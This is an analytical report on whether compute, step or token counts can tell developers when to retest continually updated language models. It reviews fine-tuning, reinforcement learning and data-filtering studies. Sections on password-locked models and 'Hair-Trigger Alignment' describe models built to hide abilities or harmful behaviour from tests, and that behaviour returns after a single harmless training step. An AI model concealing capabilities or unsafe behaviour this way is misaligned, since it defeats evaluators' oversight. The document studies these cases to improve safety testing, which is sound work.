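When the fine-tuned model tried to stop thinking, Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the attempt and added the word "Wait", so that it carried on and often corrected itself. This raised the AIME score from 50.0 to 56.7 per cent, or two more problems. Of the total rise of 30 points, 23.3 appeared after training, and 6.7 came from this intervention, which changes no weights and adds nothing to any training count. The benefit levelled off after about six repetitions, and blocking the model too often sent it into loops.

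Some of the 23.3 points also depend on thinking time, because the training taught the model to think for about 7,000 tokens per AIME problem. But thinking time alone does not explain the gain, because training also changed what the model could do with that time. Muennighoff and colleagues gave the original model up to 64 attempts at each problem and took the most common answer, and it still scored lower than the trained model. A model trained on cut-off examples thought for 20,721 tokens per problem, three times as long as the final model, and scored 20 points lower.

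More thinking probably helps most with problems that a model can work out in steps, since it can't supply facts that the model never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) varied the thinking time of 14 models and found that increasing it was not yet effective for tasks that depend heavily on knowledge.

An update can also change how much a model gains from thinking longer. *Budget Internalization* (2026) studied small models after reinforcement learning that cut off every attempt at a fixed length. The models became more accurate within that length but gained less from going beyond it. A developer who retests at a single thinking length could therefore miss an improvement, or record one that looks quite different at another length.

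### One problem, two million attempts

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained models on a single maths problem. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion weights. One of the problems they used asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail, and the last step is to find the cube root of 2,048. Before this training, the model could already nearly solve it. In 128 attempts, 57.8 per cent of its answers were 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, although the answer key gave 12.8.

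After reinforcement learning on a single problem, a model's score on MATH500 rose from 36.0 to 74.0 per cent. Training on a single geometry problem raised the model's average over six maths tests from 17.6 to 35.7 per cent, compared with 35.9 per cent after training on a set of 1,209 problems that included that problem.

"One example" describes the data but understates the amount of training. In each round, the model made 1,024 attempts at the problem and was trained on them in eight gradient steps. The best result on the sail problem came after 1,860 rounds, which is 1.9 million attempts and 14,880 gradient steps. Wang and colleagues capped attempts at 3,072 tokens. At eight FLOP per weight per token, two for writing and six for training, the run used at most 7.0 × 10^19 FLOP. That is up to 15 times the compute of the thousand-example update, on a model with a twentieth of the weights. A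 counter would have to include the model's own attempts to register this run, because the count of training examples is one.

However, much of the gain came long before the end. Trained on another single problem, from number theory, the model reached 64.0 per cent at the first saved checkpoint, after 20 rounds. By then it had taken 160 gradient steps and used at most 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP. A developer relying on Khatri and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning, which starts slowly, would expect very little from so short a run.

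Training logs can also make learning look finished while test scores are still rising. The model's success rate on the sail and geometry problems approached 100 per cent within 100 rounds, but the average test score of the model trained on the geometry problem rose by another 9.9 points between rounds 500 and 2,000.

| Update | Gradient steps | Compute (FLOP) | Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
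| 1,000 worked problems, 32 billion weights | 315 | 4.5 × 10^18 | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| 817 worked problems, 32 billion weights | depends on batch and passes | at most 2.6 × 10^18 per pass | AIME 2024 | 16.5 | 57.1 |
| One number theory problem, 20 rounds, 1.5 billion weights | 160 | at most 7.5 × 10^17 | MATH500 | 36.0 | 64.0 |
| The sail problem, 1,860 rounds, 1.5 billion weights | 14,880 | at most 7.0 × 10^19 | MATH500 | 36.0 | 74.0 |

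Data selection matters in reinforcement learning, as it does in training on worked solutions. In *LIMR* (2025), training on 1,389 selected problems matched or beat training on the full set of 8,523.

The subject of the training data also poorly predicts where gains will appear. Wang and colleagues found that training on one geometry problem raised the model's score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 48.0 to 55.8 per cent, while training on the 1,209 maths problems lowered it to 42.2. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports significant gains in physics, chemistry and biology from a single well-chosen maths problem, and larger gains from a problem its researchers wrote to combine several subjects. A developer who retested only the subjects in the training data would have missed these gains.

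### Very small adapters

An update can also be small in the sense that it trains very few weights, as with low-rank adapters. At rank 1, the matrices B and A in the update W + BA are a single column and a single row. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries, while B and A together have 8,192 trainable numbers, or one for every 2,048 entries in W. BA has the same shape as W, so even a rank-1 adapter can change all 16.8 million entries, but every row of the change must be a multiple of the same row.

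*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) compared low-rank adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning. On small and medium-sized sets of worked examples, the adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning did, provided that their rank was high enough for the data and they covered all of the model's layers. Researchers had often put adapters in the attention layers, but most of a model's weights are in the other layers. An adapter with 250 million weights in the attention layers alone did worse than one with 240 million in the other layers.

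The rank an adapter needs depends on how much there is to learn, which Thinking Machines estimates in bits. A language model's loss on typical training text is about one bit per token, so memorising a data set takes at most about one bit for each of its tokens. Earlier research found that a network can store about two bits per weight. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has three million weights, 0.04 per cent as many as the model's eight billion, and could hold about six million bits. By this estimate, it could memorise the thousand-example set, which has 4.7 million tokens.

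At a billion tokens a day, a rank-256 adapter on all the layers of the same model, with about 700 million weights, would be full after roughly a day and a half. These are rough limits, because memorising text takes more capacity than learning what is useful in it, and Thinking Machines considers it an open question how much capacity useful learning needs. In its experiments, adapters that ran out of room kept improving, but more slowly than full fine-tuning, and lower-rank adapters ran out sooner. Thinking Machines accepts earlier evidence that adapters do worse than full fine-tuning on very large data sets. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) had compared the two on about 100,000 pairs of prompts and responses and on about 20 billion tokens of plain text.

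Reinforcement learning needs much less adapter capacity. If each attempt is scored only as right or wrong, the score gives about one bit of information about what the developer wants, however many tokens the model wrote. In one of the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems. That gives about 320,000 bits, a tenth of the number of weights in a rank-1 adapter, and rank-1 adapters reached the same peak score as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines predicts that an adapter could also reproduce the training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which used 5.3 million attempts, but has not tested this.

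The share of weights that an update trains is nearly useless as a trigger for retesting, because a rank-1 adapter can match an update to every weight. Compute is also a little misleading. For an N-by-N matrix, full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiply-and-add operations per token, while an adapter of rank R takes 2N² + 6NR. At low rank that is about two-thirds as many, so a developer who uses adapters can train on about 50% more tokens before reaching a fixed FLOP limit for retesting.

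Token counts have a different weakness, because by Thinking Machines' estimate a model takes in about a thousand times less information per token from reinforcement learning than from worked examples. A single token count for both would mostly reflect the reinforcement learning. Counting bits of information instead would not fix this, because one of Wang and colleagues' control runs, described below, gained 27 points without any reward.

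### Abilities hidden on purpose

In all these experiments, nobody knows exactly what the model could have done before the update. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) removed that uncertainty by deliberately hiding an ability. The experimenters trained models to answer well when a prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a weaker model. The password was an innocuous sentence at the beginning and end of the prompt. Most of the training examples with weak answers contained a wrong password, so that the model would learn to answer well only when given the right one.

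Testing a password-locked model with its password shows experimenters how much ability there is to recover without it. Training on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden performance, but recovery became unreliable when the experimenters had no good demonstrations.

The first result is strong evidence against relying on a count of compute or updates, because a handful of examples adds almost nothing to either. But the locked models had lost their performance through fine-tuning, and reversing a recent change of that kind may be easier than bringing out an ability the base run left unused. The second result matters more for dangerous abilities, because on the hardest tasks a tester may be unable to write or find a demonstration better than the model's own answers.

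### Was the ability already there?

The main objection to using these studies against compute and update counts is that the base run had already taught the models to reason and the updates only brought the ability out. Muennighoff and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and Ye and colleagues base their whole account on it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which revisits the thousand-example experiment, treats the result as proof that the ability was latent.

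A large gain from a small update doesn't by itself prove the objection that the ability was already latent in the model. If "latent" just means that a small update is enough to produce an ability, the objection is true by definition and explains nothing. Supporting it requires evidence that the updates could have taught the model little, and some of the control runs provide that evidence.

The best evidence is a run with no reward, in which Wang and colleagues removed the part of training that favours correct answers and kept only a term that encourages varied output. After 20 rounds, the model's score on MATH500 had risen from 36.0 to 63.4 per cent, almost the same as after 20 rounds of training with reward on the number theory problem. The run contained no information about which answers were right, so it can hardly have taught the model mathematics.

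On one test problem, the untrained model had repeated the word "Highlight" and never given a final answer. Wang and colleagues think that for some training problems, most of the gain came from fixing failures like this, as did much of the gain from the full set of 1,209 problems. On MATH500, training for variety alone produced about 70 per cent of the gain that the geometry problem produced with reward. It did less on harder material, producing only about 40 per cent of the corresponding gain on the average of the six tests.

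Wrong answers also did surprisingly little harm. When Wang and colleagues changed the answer to the sail problem to 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes guessed, the score on MATH500 still rose to 57.0 per cent. In the thousand-example set, the graders judged only 53.6 per cent of the worked solutions correct. The model seems to have learned a way of working from the examples (trying, checking, starting again) rather than particular results.

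A comparison between base models supports the same conclusion. Ye and colleagues also trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on their 817 problems. It is an older model of the same size and design, pretrained on less mathematics of lower quality. It scored 10.0 per cent on the AIME, compared with 57.1 per cent for the newer model. Both scores were measured after training, so they don't show how much each model gained.

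In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began with almost the same average over the six maths tests, 17.5 and 17.6 per cent. After reinforcement learning on the same 1,209 problems, the Llama model had gained 2.3 percentage points and the Qwen model 18.3. The Qwen model's pretraining had focused on mathematics, while the Llama model had already been trained to follow instructions, which may have already fixed its formatting errors. A developer could not have predicted from the release scores or the amount of this training which model would improve much more.

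In other control runs, training on 1,000 examples chosen for variety of subject did not raise the model's AIME score, and training on 100,000 ordinary solutions made the model worse. These results weaken the objection, because if the model already had the ability and training only had to bring it out, almost any maths data should have worked. Good data was necessary, and the update must have carried some information, even if only about how to reason at length.

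A different worry is that the models had already seen the test questions. Muennighoff and colleagues removed any training question that shared a run of eight words or so with a test question, but this filter covers only their own examples. If the base run included the tests, fine-tuning might just have made memorised answers easier to reach. The 2025 AIME, which took place after they had built their first model, offers a partial check:

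| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, reasoning from Gemini | 50.0 | 26.7 |
| 1,000 examples, reasoning from R1 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| 817 examples | 56.3 | 44.6 |
| OpenAI's o3-mini, lowest effort setting | 56.3 | 42.1 |

The first model lost almost half its score on the new exam. The o3-mini model also did worse on it, so the 2025 problems may have been harder. The gain can't be computed without the original Qwen model's score on those problems. Ye and colleagues' tests in Chinese are stronger evidence of a real gain. Their training set contained no Chinese problems, yet the score on a 2024 Chinese secondary-school mathematics competition rose from 27.3 to 75.4 per cent. Memorised answers probably inflate some of the gains on older tests but are unlikely to account for most of them.

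For competition mathematics, the objection is largely right, but it may not hold for skills that depend on facts the base model never learned. It is also less reassuring than it may seem, because ordinary testing would not have found the ability. Even with 64 attempts per problem, the original model did worse than the fine-tuned one, so a careful tester who relied on repeated sampling at release would still have underestimated the model.

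### Counting the gain at release

If a small update mostly brings out what is already in the weights, the safety margin of the release test should account for its effect. A developer can measure that effect by fine-tuning a copy of the model before release and testing the copy too. If the copy of the model in the earlier example scores 52 per cent after training on 1,000 good examples, the real margin below the threshold of 60 is 8 points, not 25. The compute or update count that triggers a retest then has to cover only what later training adds beyond that.

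The thousand-example update used seven chip-hours, so a developer could try 50 different training sets in fewer than the 394 chip-hours that training on the whole collection took. There is some evidence that the gain levels off quickly as examples are added. On AIME 2025, the model trained on 1,000 examples of R1's reasoning scored 50.0 per cent, and a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples scored 49.6. The AIME 2024 results are less clear, because Muennighoff and colleagues give two scores for DeepSeek's model, 58.3 and 72.6, and the second is well above the 56.7 of the small update.

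Dangerous abilities would be harder to test this way than maths. A program can mark an AIME answer instantly, but it takes an expert to judge a laboratory protocol or to write a thousand good ones for training. The choice of examples alone moved the AIME score by more than 20 points, so a low score from the fine-tuned copy might only mean that the developer picked the wrong data. As in any such test, the score is a lower bound on what the model could do after fine-tuning.

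The bound can also go out of date while the model stays the same. Seven days after releasing their first model, Muennighoff and colleagues released a version trained on R1's reasoning. With the same training questions, original weights and training procedure, it scored 50.0 per cent on AIME 2025, up from 26.7. A developer who had tested a copy trained on the best data available in the first week would have underestimated the model by 23 points in the second, because someone else had released a better teacher model. The margin therefore needs to allow for better training data as well as more training, and a count of the developer's own steps, tokens or FLOP cannot show when better data has used up that margin.

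## Experiments that track capability over long training

Most of the experiments on small updates tested a model before training and again at the end, but whether a limit on steps or tokens works depends on how capability changes in between. If a developer retests every 1,000 steps, the limit protects people only when no stretch of 1,000 steps can raise capability by more than the safety margin. Scores from the start and end of a run cannot show that.

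The two most directly relevant studies had opposite results. In one, models slowly learned a subject that was new to them over 10,000 steps of training on it. In the other, models that had passed their safety tests began giving harmful answers after a single step.

### Ten thousand steps on a missing subject

The best evidence in favour of counters comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025). To make models safer, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out biology that is harmless in itself but that someone would need to understand before working on a biological weapon. They removed it from the training data before the base run began. They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens per model, and changed only the data.

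The filter used a list of 6,178 specialist terms. Its strict version dropped every document that contained two or more of them, which removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main part of the base run. A lighter version did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it sent the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept some of them.

To measure the missing knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of about 1,200 questions with four options each. A model that always picks the longest answer scores 46 per cent on this set, so they made two harder versions. For the first, they removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In the second, which has 1,076 questions, the model rates each answer separately without seeing the others.

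| Model | Multiple choice, harder version (%) | Answers rated separately (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strict filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Lighter filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | – |

The filtered models lost between 8 and 12 points on the missing subject and almost nothing elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on scientific papers from that subject for 10,000 steps, covering 305 million tokens in two passes. This fine-tuning used about 32 times the steps and 13 times the tokens of the thousand-example update that raised a maths exam score by 23 points, but only 0.055 per cent as many tokens as the base run.

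Every model's score rose during this training. EleutherAI, one of the groups behind the work, reports in *Deep Ignorance* that the filtered models were still noticeably worse on the subject than the unfiltered model. EleutherAI claims only that filtering makes a model resistant, and does not expect it to withstand an unlimited amount of good training data.

Two comparisons help explain the slow rise. In one, O'Brien and colleagues took the unfiltered model, which had learned the subject, and applied circuit breaking after the base run. This safeguard scrambles a model's internal processing of a topic. In the other, they repeated the fine-tuning with ordinary Wikipedia text instead of biology papers.

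| Starting model | Fine-tuning data | Score on the missing subject |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned the subject | Biology papers | Rose, but stayed below the unfiltered model |
| Never learned the subject | Wikipedia text | Did not improve |
| Learned it, then had it suppressed | Biology papers | Returned to the unfiltered level after a small amount of training |
| Learned it, then had it suppressed | Wikipedia text | Suppression quickly stopped working |

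A counter would give the same reading for all four jobs. Retesting at 1,000 steps would probably be early enough in the first job and unnecessary in the second. It would probably be too late in the other two, since O'Brien and colleagues report that fine-tuning consistently undid earlier safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps or fewer.

The slow curve therefore depends on what the base run left out. A developer who filtered a subject out of the training data has some reason to expect slow learning and can set a limit accordingly. Most developers would have to assume that their model already knows a good deal about the subject, so the evidence from small updates applies to them.

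### How far the slow curve can be trusted

The models in this experiment were weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped the base run once the unfiltered model passed 50 per cent on the original test, and they say their models are not competitive with others of similar size. On the harder multiple-choice version, the unfiltered model scored only 18 points above guessing. A filtered model that recovered everything the unfiltered one knew would gain no more than about nine points, so the test had little room to show a steep curve. It is unknown whether a model with a hundred times as many weights would learn the missing subject as slowly.

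Part of any rise in scores may also come from better test-taking. In a further experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false content, then trained filtered models on the rewritten papers. These should have taught nothing useful, but training on them often raised scores. The researchers suspect the papers made the models better at exploiting hints in the questions. If so, real knowledge may have risen more slowly than the scores, which would slightly strengthen the case for counters.

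They acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much. Anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be scarcer than compute, because the makers of the WMDP data sets and tests reported spending over $200,000 to create them.

That reasoning applies to outsiders who download a model, but a developer who trains on what users type may receive expert material for free. At a billion tokens a day, the developer would train on 305 million tokens in about seven hours, though most of them would concern other subjects. If one token in 1,000 dealt with the dangerous subject, the model would need 305 days to see as much material on it as in this experiment, and if one in 100 did, it would need about a month.

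A count of tokens on the dangerous subject would therefore be far more informative than a count of all tokens, but someone has to decide which tokens are relevant. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter to remove documents, but a developer could use the same kind of filter to count them. Their term list caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents in a test set, although around half of what it flagged was irrelevant. A count based on such a list would be too high, which is safer for a retesting trigger than a count that is too low. Building and applying the whole filter took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training.

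Their compute figures also show how loosely a FLOP count can be defined. Their base run used 8.32 FLOP per weight per token instead of the usual six, mainly because the software recalculated some intermediate results to save memory. For the same training, a developer who measured FLOP on the hardware would reach a limit after about 28 per cent fewer tokens than one who assumed six per weight per token.

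Even a perfect count of relevant training tokens would miss information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, and close to the unfiltered model with the abstract in the prompt. No weights changed, so every count of training would have been zero. A model with a search tool can find such documents itself, so a developer who tests it without the tool would overestimate the safety margin.

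Filtering also seems to protect against only some kinds of change. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, which had been trained on data with toxic text filtered out, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They speculate that this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge. If they are right, the slow curve applies to knowledge and is little help in predicting how quickly a model's behaviour can change.

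### Why a test cannot vouch for the next step

The strongest argument against compute and update counts concerns behaviour. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of forbidden pairs, each a question and an answer that the model must not give to it. The paper defines a model as aligned if it never gives any of these answers, and as robustly aligned for a set of training data if it still gives none of them after one gradient step of any size on that data.

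Their theorem has two parts, and both hold for any list of forbidden pairs and any training data, under mild technical conditions. First, a model being aligned now does not guarantee that it will be aligned after one step. Second, no black-box test, which only puts questions to the model and reads its answers, can establish that the model is robustly aligned, even with unlimited questions. The training data can be entirely harmless and unrelated to the forbidden answers.

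A model with two weights, a and b, shows why. Its output is a × b × x. With a = 1 and b = 1, it gives the same output for every x as with a = 10 and b = 0.1, because both products equal 1. If both versions train for one step on a single example where x is 1 and the right answer is 2, with a learning rate of 0.01, the step adds 0.01 × b to a and 0.01 × a to b.

| Version | Weights before | Output before | Weights after one step | Output after |
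|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.01 and 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Second | 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 10.001 and 0.2 | 2.00 |

Before the update, the two versions would answer any question identically, and a training log would record one step on one example for each. Yet one version barely changed, while the other learned the answer completely. The size of the change depends on how the model's weights are arranged, which can't be determined from its answers.

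A large network has vastly more ways than a small one to arrange its weights without changing its answers. Bakman and colleagues prove that there is a network that answers every question exactly as a safe one does but gives a forbidden answer after a single training step. A second theorem extends this to many forbidden answers, and the number that can be hidden in a network may grow in proportion to its size. In a small experiment with low-rank adapters, the amount of random text that could be hidden in a model and recovered after one step grew roughly in line with the rank, for ranks from 2 to 16.

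The theorem proves that such models exist, but not how common they are, and a developer who trained a model in the ordinary way would have no particular reason to think it was one of them. Because such models exist, supporters of step limits cannot argue that a model that passed a thorough test must be safe for at least a few more steps.

### One step, then two hundred

To demonstrate the effect, Bakman and colleagues also built language models that behave this way, starting from two public models with about three billion and seven billion weights. They then ran ordinary training steps on harmless data and compared the altered models with the originals.

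On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, a separate model judged 95.4 per cent of the altered smaller model's responses safe. That figure fell to 8.5 per cent after one step on 32 general-purpose examples. The same step lowered the original model's figure from 97.5 to 97.3 per cent. The altered model also stopped answering trivia questions honestly, and its accuracy fell from 54.9 to 6.2 per cent. In another test, it concealed all the facts about invented authors before the step and revealed all of them afterwards.

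The researchers then kept training the altered model on two separate sets of examples from the same harmless collection. The table gives the share of responses judged safe on AdvBench and on HarmfulQA, a set of 1,960 harmful questions.

| Steps | AdvBench, first set (%) | AdvBench, second set (%) | HarmfulQA, first set (%) | HarmfulQA, second set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 94.7 | 94.7 |
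| 1 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 42.7 | 42.6 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 45.9 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 46.6 | 51.0 |
| 50 | 5.4 | 21.0 | 46.1 | 54.3 |
| 100 | 17.1 | 34.2 | 48.8 | 54.9 |
| 200 | 18.5 | 31.7 | 47.4 | 57.1 |

Almost all the damage occurred in the first step, and further training made the model somewhat safer. A retest after 200 steps would still have found a serious problem, though not at its worst. The limit would not have protected people who used the model before then.

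Even with a single step, the result depended on the kind of data and the size of the step. One step on maths problems left the altered model's AdvBench score at 92.3 per cent, so it would have looked almost safe. When the researchers used a step ten times as large, on a version of the model built for steps of that size, one step on maths problems caused it to give harmful answers to most requests.

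These experiments did not measure capability in the sense of the release test. The altered models learned nothing new, since 32 everyday examples could hardly have taught them facts about invented authors that were not already in the weights. The password-locked models similarly regained their abilities after a few good demonstrations. The theorem is broader than the experiments, because a forbidden answer could also be the correct answer to a dangerous technical question. A model's competence might then stay hidden during a release test and appear after a routine update, though Bakman and colleagues did not test this.

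They leave open whether anything so extreme arises unintentionally, and do not claim that it is common. They think milder versions, in which behaviour worsens after many harmless updates, may occur naturally. They also concede that their altered language models, unlike the networks in the proof, do not match the originals on every question, so a broad enough test might have revealed the alterations. They reply that anyone preparing such a model could make it behave well on any fixed benchmark.

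The unaltered models provide some evidence in favour of counters. After one ordinary training step on any of four kinds of data, most of their scores were within a few points of their starting values. The largest fall in safe responses was from 85.2 to 78.6 per cent on AdvBench, in the seven-billion-parameter model after a step on maths problems. Ordinary models therefore seem fairly stable over a single small step, as a counter requires, but these results do not show whether they are stable over thousands.

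A developer could check for a hair trigger by training a copy of the model for one step and then testing the copy, much as it might fine-tune a copy before release to bring out latent ability. The step takes almost no compute. But the copy would have to train on the kinds of data that the deployed model will see, because a check that used only maths problems would have passed the altered model.

### When more training lowers ability

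Each of these experiments followed a single stretch of training on one kind of data, whereas continual training consists of many updates on changing data. The same weights hold many abilities, and a gradient step adjusts them only to reduce the error on the current batch. Training on new material can therefore damage old abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

A single training step can damage a model's capabilities if the step is too large. Bakman and colleagues found that an unaltered seven-billion-weight model broke down after one step ten times the usual size. One of their altered models could still answer questions about real authors after a step of normal size, but after the large step its score for overlap with reference answers fell from 0.94 to 0.37. Capability declined more slowly in the maths experiments, where the model trained on 100,000 ordinary solutions ended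 with a lower exam score than it began with.

A counter only goes up, whether the model has gained ability or had a harmful or harmless loss of it. When a dangerous ability has declined, a retest costs money and finds no new danger. It would be a more serious mistake for the developer to then use the lower score as a new starting point. If a model scores 35 per cent at release and 28 per cent after six months of updates on unrelated work, its margin below a threshold of 60 would appear to have grown from 25 points to 32.

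That extra margin may not be real. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them, which later training on a relevant task can quickly remove. The suppressed biology knowledge, which returned after a small amount of fine-tuning, fits this finding. Until better evidence exists, developers would probably be safer measuring the margin from the model's highest score to date.

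A model can also forget safe behaviour while keeping dangerous abilities, so the developer needs to score each separately on the same version of the model.

### The shapes of the curves

Experiments so far have found at least five patterns or variations other than a straight-line rise in capability. Any of the counters would work for a straight-line rise after a little calibration, but a fixed step limit works much better for some of the others than for the rest.

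| Shape of the curve | Where it appeared | What a limit of 1,000 steps would do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow rise | Filtered models trained on the missing subject | Call for a test while the gain is probably still small |
| Flat | Filtered models trained on Wikipedia text | Call for tests that find nothing new |
| Early jump, then slower gains | Reinforcement learning on one maths problem, which added 28 points in the first 160 steps | Call for a test after most of the gain |
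| Slow start, steep middle, plateau | Long reinforcement learning runs | Depends on where the run has got to |
| Sudden collapse of safe behaviour, then partial recovery | Models built to have a hair trigger | Call for a test after the worst point |
| Decline | Training on 100,000 ordinary maths solutions | Call for a test that finds a lower score |

A fixed limit of 1,000 steps works well only for the slow rise, because the gain between tests stays small wherever the count starts. Lowering the limit would catch the early jump but require far more tests. Each step in the biology experiment covered about 30,500 tokens. At that rate, a developer training on a billion tokens a day takes about 33,000 steps daily, so a limit of 100 steps would require about 330 tests a day, and even that would be too slow to catch a change that takes only a few steps.

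Compute and update counts don't show a developer which of these curves its model is on, so it has to test intermediate checkpoints to find out. Researchers seldom publish such tests. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It tested safeguards against harmful fine-tuning at 21 points along each run, and in all 72 protected runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release.

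The gap matters to people who have to explain an incident as well as to those who set limits. In the position paper *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) propose that investigators use intermediate checkpoints to find when a change in a model's behaviour first emerged. They also ask for placebo controls, which separate the effect of a particular intervention from general drift. The Wikipedia runs in the biology experiment served as such controls.

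They compare each checkpoint with the one immediately before it and count a behavioural shift when the difference exceeds a chosen threshold, so they can miss a series of small changes. In their imagined example, a medical assistant advises people with urgent symptoms to seek immediate help 85 per cent of the time, then 90 per cent after fine-tuning, then 20 per cent after a change in how it is prompted. With a threshold of ten points, only the last change counts. But a model that gained five points on a dangerous ability in each of five updates would use up a 25-point margin without any single update crossing the threshold. A retesting rule should instead compare each checkpoint with the last version that had a full assessment.

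Simple tests take so little compute that developers could run them on more checkpoints. The harder multiple-choice test has 868 questions. If each question is about 200 tokens long, running the whole test takes roughly as much compute as two steps of the biology fine-tuning, so testing every 100 steps would add about 2 per cent to the training compute. This estimate does not apply to tests that require long reasoning or expert judges.

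Precision is a harder limit. A score of around 40 per cent on 868 questions has a 95 per cent interval of about three points either side. If the two results are independent, a difference of less than about five points between two checkpoints could be chance, so the test could detect a jump but not the start of a slow rise. Comparing the checkpoints question by question would lower that threshold somewhat. The 30-problem maths exam behind many of the small-update results has an interval of about 18 points either side for a model that solves half of it, which is too wide to distinguish one curve shape from another.

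## Records of deployed models that are updated often

Companies that make AI products have commercial reasons to measure the effect of each update they release. If counts of steps, tokens or compute track capability, there should be evidence of it in their records. Some of these companies have described their updates in detail, and at least one has released new weights to users several times a day, but none of the accounts reports an amount of training together with a capability score.

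### Models that change several times a day

The fullest accounts come from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Its Tab model guesses a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day and that Cursor trained it on which suggestions people accepted. This is online reinforcement learning, in which the attempts and rewards come from people using the product rather than from a prepared set of problems.

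The method's formula for adjusting the weights works only on suggestions that the current version made, so after each update Cursor has to send the new version to users and collect fresh data. In September 2025 one round took 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 versions a day.

Jain explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, showing it earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, or p − 0.25, so the model earns more by showing nothing whenever p is below 25 per cent. If Cursor changed the two rewards to 0.5 and −0.5, the break-even point would rise to 50 per cent and the model would show far fewer suggestions, with the same number of training steps and tokens.

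The model trained this way made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so on the same number of requests people would accept about as many suggestions as before and reject far fewer. The training seems mainly to have taught the model when not to make a suggestion. That is useful to programmers, but it is little evidence that the model became better at writing code.

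Cursor's Composer model reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a training cycle that could deliver a new version every five hours. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer 1.5's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

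Those gains look small beside the likely compute. A later version, Composer 2.5, uses 32 billion weights for each token, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. If a cycle trained a model of that size on two billion tokens, it would use about 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP by the usual rule of six FLOP per weight per token. That is about 85 times the compute of the thousand-example update that raised a maths exam score by 23 points. The two results measure different things, and Cursor may train on only part of what it collects. Jackson and colleagues also report that rewards from real users are noisy and that the model needs very large batches to make any progress, which may explain why the gains were small.

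Large batches also make step counts and token counts trigger tests at different times. If each of Tab's rounds is one gradient step, as Jain's description suggests but does not state, a limit of 1,000 steps would let the model train for two to three months between tests. A limit of a billion tokens for Composer could require a test in every cycle.

| Model | How often the weights changed | What the developer trained on | Checks before release |
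|---|---|---|---|
| Tab (September 2025) | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | Accepted and rejected suggestions | None described |
| Composer (March 2026) | As often as every five hours | Billions of tokens of use per cycle | Cursor's own coding tests |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT (May 2024 to May 2025) | Five major updates | Model answers, then reinforcement learning with several rewards | Automated tests, expert trials, safety tests, a trial on some users |

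SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the editor became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The posts on Tab and Composer describe practice in 2025 and early 2026, and SpaceX may train differently.

### The large developers

Jain called Cursor's approach unusual, because most developers trained on fixed data sets and released a new model every few months. Releases have since become more frequent. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between January and 18 November 2026, or nearly one a week. OpenAI released 14 of them, including GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra within about two months. It is unclear from the names whether GPT-6.2 Astra is GPT-6 Astra with further training or a model from a different base run, so the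 number of releases is a poor measure of the number of updates.

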